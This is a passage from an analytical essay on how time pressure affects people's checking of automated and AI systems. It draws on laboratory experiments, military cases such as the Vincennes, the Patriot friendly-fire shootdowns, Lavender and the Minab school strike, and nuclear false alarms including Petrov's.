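An expert who first estimated 20%, saw an AI estimate of 40% and settled on 30% would score 10 / (10 + 10), or 0.5. The average score was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. The measure is flawed because an expert who moved away from the AI's estimate, from 20% to 10%, would still score 10 / (30 + 10), or 0.25. If the countdown made the experts less consistent from one round to the next, that alone could raise the score. But in a separate analysis that took direction into account, the experts also gave the AI's estimate more weight under the countdown.

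Relying on the AI seems to have helped on average. When the experts worked alone, their average error was 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI, it was 11.7 without the countdown and 12.2 with it.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) used a task in which people could check an AI's recommendations by reasoning. Participants prescribed medicines to fictional aliens by applying logical rules to their symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Some participants saw a timer that allowed 60 seconds per alien, though they could overrun it. The researchers defined overreliance as the share of second-best or wrong recommendations that a participant followed.

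In an experiment with 316 people, timers raised overreliance from 41% to 59% when the recommendation appeared alongside the question. When participants had to answer before seeing the recommendation, overreliance rose from 36% to 44%, an increase the researchers call marginal. They suggest that a recommendation acts as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust their judgement, and that hurried people stop adjusting sooner.

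Of these experiments, this one supports premise 3 most clearly, because the AI was wrong often enough for the researchers to measure whether people noticed. It also shows how average accuracy can hide the problem. Under time pressure, participants who saw the advice first cut their time per alien from 76 to 41 seconds, yet their average score fell only from 0.77 to 0.74. The average score of people without an AI fell from 0.66 to 0.51. An organisation that tracked only overall scores would conclude that its hurried staff were doing almost as well as before, although they were accepting many more of the machine's mistakes.

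### Why the results differ

In the luggage experiment, participants did half the trials with a machine that indicated whether a bag contained a weapon. Rieger and colleagues found no sign that hurried people relied on it more. They contrast this with earlier experiments by Stephen Rice and others, in which extreme time pressure made people follow an automated aid more. According to Rosbach and colleagues, a later experiment by Rieger and Manzey found less reliance under time pressure.

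Part of the explanation may be how good the machine was compared with the person.

| | Unaided accuracy | Machine's accuracy | Effect of hurry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | about 63–68% | 92% | More answers changed |
| Swaroop and colleagues | 51–66% | 70% | More poor advice followed when it came first |
| Rieger and colleagues | 88% | 85% | No greater dependence found |

The luggage screeners did slightly better alone than with the machine, so they had little reason to rely on it. But people who match faces badly after a two-second look have good reason to trust a system that is right 92% of the time. Similarly, in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a set of experiments on classifying shapes, participants were more likely to seek a machine's help on difficult tasks and were more influenced by it. Since time pressure makes a task harder, some of what looks like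 carelessness may be a reasonable response to knowing less.

It also matters when people run short of time. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Cao and others in which people judged a case, saw an AI's advice and could then revise their answer. Cutting the time before the first judgement didn't consistently increase reliance on the AI, and cutting the time for revision usually reduced it. This suggests that people in a hurry tend to keep the answer already in place, which is the machine's if its recommendation appears first.

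Errors are also hard to study realistically, because a machine as accurate as a good warning system makes too few of them for researchers to measure how often people catch them, and a machine that makes enough would be too unreliable for an air force to install. The evidence that time pressure increases reliance on machines is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes people miss more errors, which comes mainly from the puzzles about aliens.

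A more basic objection is that checking can do harm. Participants in the face experiment reached about 79% accuracy with the system's help, while the system alone would have scored 92%, so they must have overruled many of its correct answers. If a machine gets 80 of 1,000 assessments wrong, a checker who catches 40 of those errors but overrules 170 correct assessments leaves 210 errors.

Whether that checker is worth having depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a machine error that gets through does *k* times as much harm as a correct answer wrongly overruled, the total harm is 80*k* without the checker and 40*k* + 170 with it, so the checker is worth having when *k* is above 4.25. If hurry halves the number of errors caught, to 20, the total with the checker rises to 60*k* + 170, and *k* has to be above 8.5.

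For a false warning of nuclear attack, *k* could be far higher than that. But it could also be low in a war, when overruling a correct warning may mean losing a ship and its crew. The face experiment is a good argument against having hurried people check passports with a system this accurate, but a much weaker argument against human checks on decisions to start a war, partly because nobody has measured a warning system's accuracy on thousands of real attacks.

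### Cadets and soldiers

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile within seven or ten seconds. The cadets then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, they switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for 702 members of the public of similar age and education. For only the trials in which the AI was wrong, and after adjusting for differences between the groups, the estimates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public.

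Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task. In practice rounds without a time limit, they got 77% right, while the public got 52%, barely above chance. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but perhaps not fully. Because both groups worked under time pressure, comparing them can't show its effect.

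The cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of trials when told that the adviser had been tested extensively, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. Test results may therefore help officers decide how much to trust a machine.

The researchers also report that, across both groups, participants rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and they call this algorithm aversion. The analysis covers about as many trials as there were easier rounds with AI advice, which suggests that it includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. If so, the 45% figure greatly overstates participants' distrust of the AI.

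Better evidence of distrust comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part in two experiments with a replica of a real targeting system (Schneier, 2026, *AI for Military Support*). Shereshevsky (2026), who carried out the research with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the machine, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

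Shereshevsky found no evidence of automation bias and fairly complains that legal scholars often assume it without testing for it. Consistent with this finding, researchers writing in the Australian Army Research Centre's journal concluded from realistic simulations of decisions to use lethal force that people may not always take an AI tool's data into account.

But distrusting machines is different from checking them, because general distrust leads people to reject good recommendations as well as bad ones. Neither Shereshevsky nor the abstract that Schneier quotes mentions a time limit, so the Israeli study is not evidence about time pressure either.

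These results seem to conflict with reports from Gaza that reviewers approved targets in about twenty seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the levels of confidence commanders were prepared to accept. Both the experiments and the reports could also be accurate, because participants in a study don't have a superior counting their approvals or hundreds more targets waiting. An experiment that gave serving officers a quota and a deadline, and varied each separately, would help to decide between these explanations.

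### From seconds to days

Most of these tasks take seconds, while leaders usually have minutes or days. One way to compare the two is the formula for time pressure. According to Hua and colleagues, people normally take five or six seconds to match two faces. If they have only two seconds, the time pressure is (5.5 − 2) / 5.5, or 0.64, which is close to the 0.67 of an officer who has four minutes for a twelve-minute check. Participants in the alien experiment took 76 seconds when nobody hurried them, so a 60-second limit is a time pressure of only (76 − 60) / 76, or 0.21, but it still increased overreliance.

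But experiments on faces and X-rays probably understate the value of extra time when people use it to collect independent evidence. Looking at two faces for longer gives people more of the same evidence, while eight more minutes would let the officer call a second radar station, whose data may not depend on the machine at all. If the officer only looks at the same screen for longer, the benefit may be no greater than in the laboratory.

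Decisions that last for days involve factors that the experiments leave out. Colleagues can point out mistakes or talk each other into them. Leaders get tired, and they make public statements that are hard to take back. The situation may also change while they deliberate, leaving even a careful answer out of date. The tendencies to drop information and to stay close to the first answer probably carry over to such decisions, but the percentages from the experiments don't.

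People may also fail to use extra time when they get it. In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people worked on the alien puzzles in four blocks, with timers in every other block. Overreliance didn't rise significantly when the timers were on, apparently because participants who had worked under time pressure kept up much the same quick pace in the blocks without it. If officers behave the same way, a commander who has spent a year demanding fast approvals can't restore careful checking just by extending the deadline.

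## Hurried military decisions, from the Vincennes to the Iran war

Real military operations include pressures that most experiments leave out, but they are harder to interpret because nobody can rerun them with a longer deadline. It helps to compare them by how much time people had, who set the limit, what the machine reported, how people responded, and whether more time would have changed the outcome.

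### Minutes to fire

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. According to the Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire.

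The ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft and guides missiles, correctly recorded the plane climbing and broadcasting a civilian code. Crew members nevertheless told Rogers that it was an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. Fogarty thought that stress and the expectation of an attack might have led them to distort what they saw. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that other investigations also blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew.

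The crew would have done better to rely more on the machine. The case therefore supports the general claim that hurried people handle evidence badly, but not the narrower claim that they fail to catch a machine's errors. Poor design also contributed, because the large screens in front of the officers didn't show altitude. They had to find it on a smaller display and compare readings to tell whether the plane was climbing.

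A few more minutes would probably have exposed the mistake, because each new altitude reading would have been higher than the last. But the captain of a nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*, tracked the same aircraft at the same time and judged it no threat. The *Sides* was not in a gun battle, which suggests that distraction mattered as well as time. The airliner's speed limited how long the crew had to decide, though Newsweek reported in 1992 that the *Vincennes* had chased the gunboats into Iranian waters, which helped put the ship in that position.

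In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its crew of two. The system had wrongly classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to the British inquiry, the battery's crew had about one minute to decide, and had trained to recognise generic threats rather than false alarms. If they had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. Ten days later, a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot, after the system misclassified the plane as a ballistic missile.

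In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) writes that Patriot crews trusted the automated classifications over human observations that contradicted them. This is close to what premise 3 predicts. In the Tornado case, even a short delay might have prevented the deaths, but a crew that waits to check whether a missile is real may die if it is. The larger mistake came earlier, in the system's design and the crews' training. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriots worked largely automatically and that their operators had learned to trust the software.

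The board also put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at about 4,000 to one. At that ratio, a system that mistakes one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile will produce as many false alarms as real ones. Operators who knew this would have had reason to doubt a single unconfirmed warning, even with only a minute to think.

### Twenty seconds per target

Reports on Israel's Lavender system in Gaza describe less time per decision, about twenty seconds, with much less reason to hurry. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites +972 Magazine's report that personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

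The Israeli military disputed this account when it appeared in April 2024. It said that it doesn't use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. But the sources were describing what they did in practice, and a rule requiring independent examination doesn't show that analysts followed it. Records of how long reviewers spent on each target, and how many they rejected, would help settle the dispute.

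One source said that reviewers mainly checked whether the target was male. That check would miss most errors, however long reviewers spent on it. Suppose the system marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and five of those 100 are women. The check would catch those five errors and miss the other 95. A man who merely shares a militant's name would pass, for example. To catch that mistake, a reviewer would need the underlying intelligence and enough time to read it.

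More time would therefore have helped only if commanders had also asked for a better check. If, as the sources say, they knew about the 10% error rate and carried on, they had decided to accept that many errors. Premise 3 is about a different problem, in which people fail to notice a machine's mistakes.

### How volume uses up time

Commanders can create a shortage of time by asking for enough cases at once, even if no single case has a deadline. If a proper review of one target takes 30 minutes, a list of 1,000 targets needs 500 hours of review. To finish within a day, a command would need about 21 people working 24 hours straight, or 63 people each working an eight-hour shift.

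With only ten people on eight-hour shifts, each target gets 4.8 minutes, and the time pressure is (30 − 4.8) / 30, or 0.84. With one person, each target gets 29 seconds.

Software that proposes targets makes the list longer without adding reviewers. If the list doubles, reviewers have half as much time for each target, even though nobody has ordered them to hurry. Unless someone limits the number of cases per reviewer, they check each target less thoroughly as the software gets faster.

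By the same arithmetic, preparation could probably remove much of the shortage with little labor. Three people working eight-hour days could complete those 500 hours in about 21 working days. This only works for targets that stay in one place, such as buildings. An armed force can do most of the checking on these before a war begins, but someone still has to look for recent changes shortly before the strike.

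### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) describes satellite images showing that the school was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016.

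The American targeting data still described the old arrangement. The New York Times (2026) reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school building as a military target when it passed the data to Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the war. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article hostile to the Trump administration, summarises what officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry told Bloomberg. They said an American analyst had noticed the changes by 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military database.

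Time pressure can't explain this part of the failure, because officials had plenty of time to correct the error. The school had been separate from the base for about ten years, and Senator Kaine complained in a letter (2026) that officials kept revalidating it as a legitimate target after the analyst raised concerns. They had no procedure for getting the correction to the people who needed it.

Hurry seems to have mattered in the last days before the war. Sources told CNN that senior commanders were rushing to provide targets and, for "expediency," bypassed warnings that their intelligence was badly out of date. Two sources said this contributed directly to the strike on the school, according to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds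 that the warnings were alerts in the Pentagon's target-development software, and that analysts couldn't update all the information before the strikes began.

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The order for an attack this large came only in the final days of February, according to Erfan, so staff had far less time to finalise targets than in earlier wars. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review intelligence is "exceedingly small." American leaders, rather than Iran, imposed this limit by choosing the date and the number of targets, and they could have left the buildings with old data for a later day. Waiting would have carried some risk if the base was about to launch boats or missiles, but the buildings would still have been there after an analyst checked a newer photograph.

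Staff cuts removed another chance to catch the error. The Pentagon had cut the staff of its offices for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, Erfan writes, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site. In the calculation above, the drop from ten reviewers to one shortens each review from 4.8 minutes to 29 seconds. These figures illustrate how a staff cut can create time pressure just as a deadline can. They aren't estimates of what happened, because other staff also checked targets.

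### What Maven did

Maven began as a Pentagon project to find people and vehicles in drone footage. The version that American forces used in Iran, the Maven Smart System, is a much broader program from the software company Palantir. It combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, and staff can use it to plan a strike within minutes instead of hours or days. It can also suggest targets and help rank them, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

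Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it didn't flag the intelligence on the school. If they checked less because they saw no alert, this was automation bias. Talbert, an Army Reserve officer, calls "The AI already checked that" one of the most dangerous phrases in an operations centre. Palantir told Bloomberg that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

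The account of the missing alert is hard to reconcile with CNN's report that commanders bypassed alerts. Both could be true if the alerts were in a different program, or if they showed only the age of the data and not that anything had changed. The difference matters for premise 3 because staff who trusted the absence of a Maven alert relied on a machine too much, while commanders who bypassed a correct warning relied on one too little.

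Former officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that human analysts were to blame rather than AI. They say the base would have been a "deliberate" target, one that planners choose in advance and lawyers can examine. Reviewers would normally look at such a target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and could ask for software to compare old and new images. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer look at the images or an internet search could have revealed the school.

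That is a good argument against blaming Maven for choosing the school, and it also suggests that the necessary check was short. If someone with the right images could have found the mistake in a few minutes, the problem was more the number of targets, a thousand, than the time each one needed. But the fact that there is normally time for review doesn't show that anyone used it for this target. Albergotti wrote in March, before CNN reported that commanders had bypassed the warnings.

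### The unpublished inquiry

An officer from outside Central Command led the Pentagon's inquiry and submitted findings in April. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported that the head of Central Command said in May the investigation was "coming to an end." An official told CNN that the inquiry had been delayed since April because the failures went back years and needed more examination. O'Connor reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released the findings.

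The public therefore doesn't know how long anyone spent reviewing this target, who decided to bypass the warnings, whether anyone asked for the comparison of images, or what Maven displayed about the site. Without these facts, nobody outside the inquiry can say how much of the failure came from the pace of the first day.

By early July, the military had also not ordered the last stage of its usual damage assessment, in which intelligence analysts study all the evidence about a strike. One official said the inquiry was meant to replace that stage. Cohen's sources said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the inquiry had learned from interviews, although commanders were still bombing Iran and could have used that information to avoid similar mistakes. The lack of feedback may also have made later checks worse.

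Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers have missed. These could help with a target like the school, provided the software has access to the database where the correction is stored. Commanders could still bypass the new alerts, and staff who know about the functions may check even less themselves.

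### Early use of Maven in Somalia

Minab is a single strike. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, looked for a wider pattern in records kept by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. Maven's early software for recognising objects in video arrived at an air base in Somalia in December 2017, and the analysis compares the two years before that date with the two years after it. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures for alleged American strikes:

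| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. If the rate had stayed at 0.39, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. So roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect the larger number of strikes, and the other 19 reflect the increase in deaths per strike.

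This doesn't show that Maven caused either increase. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities." Until then, officers had needed near certainty that the target was present and that a strike wouldn't harm civilians. The administration loosened that rule and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Either change could have produced more strikes and more deaths without Maven. The Pentagon also doesn't disclose which strikes used Maven, so Airwars can't compare those strikes with others.

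The figures count against the claim that AI made these strikes safer, since civilian deaths per strike went up, but Maven could have prevented some deaths while the looser rules caused more. The early software was often inaccurate. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which human analysts identified 84% of objects correctly and Maven identified about 60%, or fewer than 30% in bad conditions. The analysis is weak evidence for premise 3 because it has no information on how long people spent checking.

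Shabibi also describes a case from the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor said that the three men inside, two of whom died, were farm workers on their way home. The American military rejected this claim. The software had found the vehicle, but someone still had to judge who was in it in the middle of a raid.

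### A false report about a Chinese ship

Earlier in 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report indicated it was carrying components related to nuclear weapons. The report was false. An analyst had used an AI chatbot that misidentified the cargo, according to four anonymous sources who spoke to CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that one source said the report "almost started a war," but officials found the error and called off the boarding.

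Military planes were already in the air when officials discovered the mistake, according to Keating, and it isn't clear how they discovered it. No one has said how long the analyst had to write the report. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident and harder to see the source.

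The case clearly shows that a chatbot's error can spread far through a military organisation, but it doesn't show that hurry was the cause. An analyst with a week to spare could have made the same mistake by trusting the chatbot. The case offers some support for premise 5, since officials could correct the report only because some time passed between the report and the boarding. They may also have been lucky. Boarding the ship would also have exposed the error, but it might have provoked China.

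Waiting is also easier with a ship than with most targets, because navies can usually follow a cargo ship for hours or days while analysts check a report against other sources. Unless this one was about to reach port, the United States could probably have delayed the boarding with little harm.

### Which cases support premise 3

| Case | Time to decide | Who set the limit | What the machine reported | Would more time have helped? |
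|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Under 4 minutes | The aircraft's approach, during a fight | Correct altitude and civilian code | Probably |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute | The approach of a supposed missile | A friendly jet as a missile | Probably |
| Lavender | Reportedly 20 seconds | Commanders | Targets, reportedly up to 10% wrong | Only with a better check |
| Minab, 2026 | Unknown | American leaders | Old data, reportedly with warnings | Probably, if spent on newer images |
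| Chinese ship, 2026 | Unknown | American commanders | The wrong cargo | Officials caught the error in time |

The Tornado case supports premise 3 most directly, because the crew accepted a machine's error under a deadline and a short wait would probably have exposed it. Lavender also supports it if the sources are right, though poor checking did at least as much harm as the pace. Minab partly supports it, because bad data put the school on the list but haste seems to have removed the last good chance to take it off. The *Vincennes* is mainly a case of stress and poor display design, and the Chinese ship is a case of bad information.

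None of these cases can show how often hurried people miss a machine's errors, because each became public after something had gone wrong or nearly had. A reviewer who rejects a bad target in thirty seconds rarely makes the news. A few successes become famous, such as nuclear false alarms that officers recognised in time, but these are no more representative than the disasters. To estimate the rate, researchers would need to know how many proposals reviewers saw, how long they spent on each and how many they turned down, including on days when nothing went wrong.

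## The nuclear launch deadline and what would remove it

Nuclear planners know roughly how long a leader would have to respond to a missile attack because they know how long the missiles take to arrive. Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands. American officials also call it launch under attack. They describe it as an option, so a president could choose to wait, but launching before the warheads land requires a decision within minutes.

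### From launch to impact

In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair, a Princeton researcher and former missile launch officer, described what would happen if Russia fired land-based missiles at the United States.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the missiles' hot exhaust |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in the threat |
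| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and call advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in flight |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president gives an order, and the Pentagon sends it to the crews |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order and prepare to fire |
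| 22–27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to land |
| 35–40 | American submarines begin to fire |

This gives the president about seven minutes after the briefing. The Congressional Research Service (2024) similarly estimates less than ten minutes. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows only two or three minutes, after subtracting the time needed to assess the warning and launch the missiles. If a president needed half an hour to question the evidence and consult advisers, the time pressure would be (30 − 7) / 30, or 0.77, with seven minutes available, and about 0.92 with two and a half minutes.

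Advisers may not help much in that time. Blair writes that some fail to join the call in time, in both exercises and real events, and that those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views. Michael Hayden, a retired general, said the system is "not designed to debate the decision," according to NTI's *New Interactive*.

The briefing also begins before the ground radars can detect anything. A president who decided at minute ten would be relying on satellites alone, but radar evidence would normally be available by minute fifteen.

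Missiles fired from submarines can arrive much sooner. Lowther and McGiffin put the flight time at about fifteen minutes. In the timeline above, briefing the president takes ten minutes and the first launch comes five minutes after the order, so a fifteen-minute flight would leave no time to deliberate. Blair adds that stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast would probably reach their targets undetected.

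William Odom, a military assistant in the White House, experienced a false alarm of this kind on 3 October 1979. The Pentagon phoned him at four in the morning to say that a warning system had detected a submarine missile launch off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that Odom told the national security adviser the call made him wonder how to use the "remaining four or five minutes." A radar had picked up part of a rocket falling out of orbit.

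### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

American officers were used to dismissing odd signals. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who investigated the system, records 3,850 calls among duty officers between January 1979 and June 1980. In 147 cases, the officers were evaluating a possible threat to North America. Four incidents led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior officials such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. None led to a missile attack conference, which includes the president.

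On 9 November 1979, someone accidentally fed a test scenario into the live warning display at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that assesses missile warnings. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains that, unlike earlier false warnings, this one resembled an all-out attack. In a memo to President Carter, included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote that officers noticed inconsistencies within a minute. The display showed more than 200 submarine missiles approaching, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and had detected nothing. Brown wrote that the officers conclusively judged the warning false in under six minutes.

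Other accounts are less reassuring. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that bomber crews boarded their planes and missile crews went on the highest alert, while Brown wrote that no nuclear forces had increased their alert. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD concluded eight minutes after the warning appeared that an "attack was underway." Brown wrote soon after the event and had access to the records, but the memo also suggested reassuring points to make to Congress and the press. The official figure of six minutes is therefore uncertain.

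The next alarm lasted longer. On 3 June 1980, a faulty 47-cent chip began putting the digit 2 in place of zeros in messages that NORAD constantly sent out to test its lines. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, reconstructed the night from declassified documents:

- **2:25 a.m.** A screen at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers, shows two submarine missiles, and 18 seconds later it shows 200.
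- **2:27** SAC orders bomber crews to start their engines.
- **2:28** NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything.
- **2:31** SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles.
- **2:37** A screen at the Pentagon shows 200 submarine missiles.
- **2:40** NORAD judges the information false.
- **2:49** The Pentagon's duty officer nevertheless calls a threat assessment conference.
- **2:51** An airborne command post takes off in the Pacific.
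- **2:58** SAC ends its alert.

The alert lasted 33 minutes, slightly longer than a land-based missile would have taken to arrive. Yet all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were false, according to Hart and Goldwater. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no plausible pattern, and different posts were seeing different numbers. The senators thought the duty officer called the higher-level conference to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig considers this explanation far too generous, and it seems odd, because the officer could have closed the incident on the call already under way.

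The fault recurred on 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. SAC again told crews to start their engines, although NORAD already knew the system was producing errors. NORAD formally rejected the warning in under four minutes, but SAC took 17 minutes to end its alert.

These incidents are evidence against a strong version of premise 3, because people in a great hurry checked a machine and got the right answer. They had time to check because the command posts received some data directly from the satellites and radars, so an officer could compare two displays in seconds. Podvig is gloomier, pointing out that officers with access to those sensors still gave a lot of weight to random numbers on a screen. The officers reached their judgement quickly, but their procedures kept moving them towards a higher alert afterwards.

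SAC later told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare the direct data with NORAD's before alerting bomber crews. Hart and Goldwater also worried that if an enemy put stray data into the system just before a real attack, officers who had learned to expect faults might lose time looking for one.

### Petrov's alarm

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the bunker near Moscow where the Soviet Union monitored its warning satellites. Sirens sounded, and the system reported one American missile, then four more. Petrov had orders to pass the warning up the chain of command, according to RFE/RL. He checked readings from other satellites, which seemed to confirm the attack, according to WGBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017).

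Petrov judged the alarm false, mainly because he reasoned that the United States would have begun a nuclear war with a barrage, not five missiles, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. He also distrusted the satellites. Ground-based radar, which would have picked up real missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual. The timing is known less precisely than for the American alarms, but Petrov apparently had to decide before the radars could confirm or rule out an attack.

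The siren and a red screen flashing "launch" made this harder. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) suggests that such alerts get an operator's attention but can worsen automation bias. Petrov resisted this bias by asking whether the warning made sense as an attack, which took little time and no extra equipment.

### What a few minutes can buy

How much should a second sensor change a leader's mind? Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given occasion is 1 in 10,000. A sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm 1 time in 1,000. These rates are made up, but they show how the reasoning works. Over ten million such occasions, there would be 1,000 attacks, and 990 of them would set off the alarm. There would also be 9,999 false alarms. The chance that an alarm means an attack is therefore

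990 / (990 + 9,999) = 9%.

A second sensor with the same error rates, whose errors are unrelated to the first's, would confirm 980 of the 990 real alarms but only about 10 of the false ones. If it confirms an alarm, the chance of attack rises to 980 / (980 + 10), or 99%. If it detects nothing, the chance falls to about 0.1%.

In Blair's timeline, the satellites report at minute 1 and the radars between minutes 10 and 15. On these assumptions, a president who launched on the satellite warning alone would start a nuclear war by mistake in ten cases out of eleven. Waiting for the radars would reduce that to one in a hundred, which is still a high risk of killing millions of people over a false alarm.

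The result depends heavily on the starting probability. In a severe crisis, when the chance of attack might be 1 in 100, a single alarm would raise that chance to 91%. The same faulty chip is more dangerous in a crisis because officers then have good reason to take a warning seriously.

Petrov's reasoning fits the same calculation. Suppose only 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with as few as five missiles, while half of all false alarms would show that few. That leaves about 10 real attacks and 5,000 false alarms, so the chance of attack falls from 9% to 0.2%. This conclusion would be weaker if a rival might begin by firing a few missiles at the leadership.

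Sensors must also fail for different reasons. The American system combines satellites that detect heat with radars that track objects, so something that fools one is less likely to fool the other. The table shows what happens if some false alarms have a cause that fools both sensors.

| Share of false alarms that fool both sensors | Chance of attack if the second confirms | Chance of attack if it detects nothing |
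|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 49% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 16% | 0.2% |

If the same cause can trigger false alarms in two sensors, their agreement is much weaker evidence of an attack, but disagreement is almost as reassuring as before. This helps explain the false alarms. In 1983, the satellites that seemed to confirm the attack belonged to the same system, so their agreement was much less informative than the fact that ground radars detected nothing. In 1979, a test scenario could appear on screens at several command posts because NORAD was sending data to all of them. A second sensor's failure to detect an attack is less reassuring if an attacker might have destroyed or jammed it.

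Less sensitive sensors would raise fewer false alarms but could miss real attacks or detect them later. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) treats the timing of a warning as a balance between these errors, with the added requirement that the warning leave enough time for the planned response. Analysts therefore have to issue warnings on weaker evidence when a plan requires a response within 20 minutes than when it allows a day.

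### What people choose in a simulation

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher in Hamburg, built a virtual-reality simulation to study how people use these minutes. Participants play the American president, learn of an incoming nuclear attack, and have a few minutes to decide whether to retaliate before the attack destroys the country's land-based missiles. *The Nuclear Biscuit*, from the Program on Science and Global Security, describes data collection in late 2021 with Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington.

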